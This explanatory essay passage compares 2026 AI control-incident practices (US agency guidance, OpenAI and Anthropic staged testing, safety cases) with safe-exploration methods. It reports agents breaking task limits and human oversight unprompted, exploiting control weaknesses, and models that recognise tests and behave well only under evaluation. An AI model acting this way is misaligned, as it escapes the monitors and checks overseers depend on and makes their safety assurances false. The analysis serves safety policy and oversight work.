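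On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for control incidents, in which an agent breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight without being told to. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarizes the conditions for starting or resuming work. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk, and operators should confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. The agencies also advise organizations to use AI systems to attack their own controls only where a mistake could not harm critical systems.

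The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says organizations should design their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. They should also assess the risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it moves to outside users. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that OpenAI relies more heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has introduced safety cases.

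A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. In 2024, AISI used a broader definition that also covers training.

If a developer must have an accepted safety case before it continues a training run, the safety case serves as a certificate. But SafeOpt's certificate is an inequality that anyone who accepts the assumptions can check, while a safety case is an argument that reviewers can disagree about. The table compares the main changes with their closest counterparts in safe exploration.

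| Change | Closest counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AISI resumes most tests after completing three promised changes | Growing the safe set in stages | A bound on how much risk each resumed test adds |
| Anthropic's partners start in isolation and check it first | A seed set | Proof that the isolation has no undiscovered weakness |
| Anthropic's partners get internet access if they can reliably halt a bad run | GoSafe's backup controller | A known rate of missed violations |
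| OpenAI holds its largest planned run while smaller runs provide evidence | Querying certified settings before expanding | A bound on how much a larger run can change the model |
| OpenAI requires a safety review between stages | A certificate for each new setting | A numerical limit and an error rate |
| US agencies advise starting only when leaders accept the risk | A safety limit | A fixed value that does not depend on who decides |

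Anthropic's rules for outside tests come closest to safe set expansion, because they begin with isolation, test the boundary and make wider access depend on a working fallback. The rules don't provide the kind of safety guarantee that SafeOpt does, but they may still prevent many accidents, since several 2026 failures involved basic problems such as an open internet connection or a missing monitor.

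### False assurance

A staged procedure can make a model seem safer than it is. Suppose five checks each miss a dangerous behaviour half the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognizing every check as a test, all five will miss it 50% of the time. A developer that relied on the 3% figure in the second case might give the model more freedom than if it had run no checks, which would make the procedure more dangerous than no testing.

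In its later assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviours before release. People can also weaken a good check. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

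One reply is to have each permission state exactly which model, conditions and assumptions it covers, and lapse when any of them changes. Another is to require evidence that the developer has fixed a known failure. Eurasia Review argues that the organization should reproduce the original failure where that is safe and show that the new controls survive a comparable challenge, because a clean restart is not enough.

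Outside reviewers may catch errors that the developer's staff share. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments will complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the assessors chosen but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may also ask for confidential evidence to be removed from published reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

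These replies work best for failures that people can reproduce, such as a gap in the isolation. They are less convincing for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, because it may show the same good behaviour in a repaired environment and to an outside reviewer.

### The cost of too much caution

Caution can also leave dangerous models unrecognized. In the worked case, a developer that skipped the test and released the model anyway would face an expected loss of 10 instead of 2. Replacing a realistic test with a safer but weaker one has a similar but smaller effect. If an isolated test recognized a dangerous model only 50% of the time, it would reduce the expected loss by 5 instead of 8. If an accident caused a loss of 1,000, the realistic test would be the better choice only if it raised the probability of an accident by less than 0.3 percentage points. Few evaluators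 could estimate the probability that precisely, so always choosing the weaker test when in doubt would let some dangerous models through.

The main reply is that a developer should not release a model it cannot test safely. Too much caution would then delay useful models instead of putting dangerous ones into use. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But this reply assumes that an unreleased model is harmless. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. One developer's restraint also doesn't stop a competitor from releasing a similar model after weaker tests.

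Extra safeguards also cost money. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI estimates its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power of the monitored activity. A large developer can afford this, but Eurasia Review warns that a standard only the largest laboratories can meet would leave smaller teams less able to find and share dangerous failures. It suggests common reporting templates and shared testing facilities.

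The objection also applies less to safe exploration than to an indefinite pause, because SafeOpt is designed to keep enlarging its safe set. A pause follows the same pattern if the evaluators state in advance what would allow them to resume. AISI did this in August and resumed most of its work about two months later.
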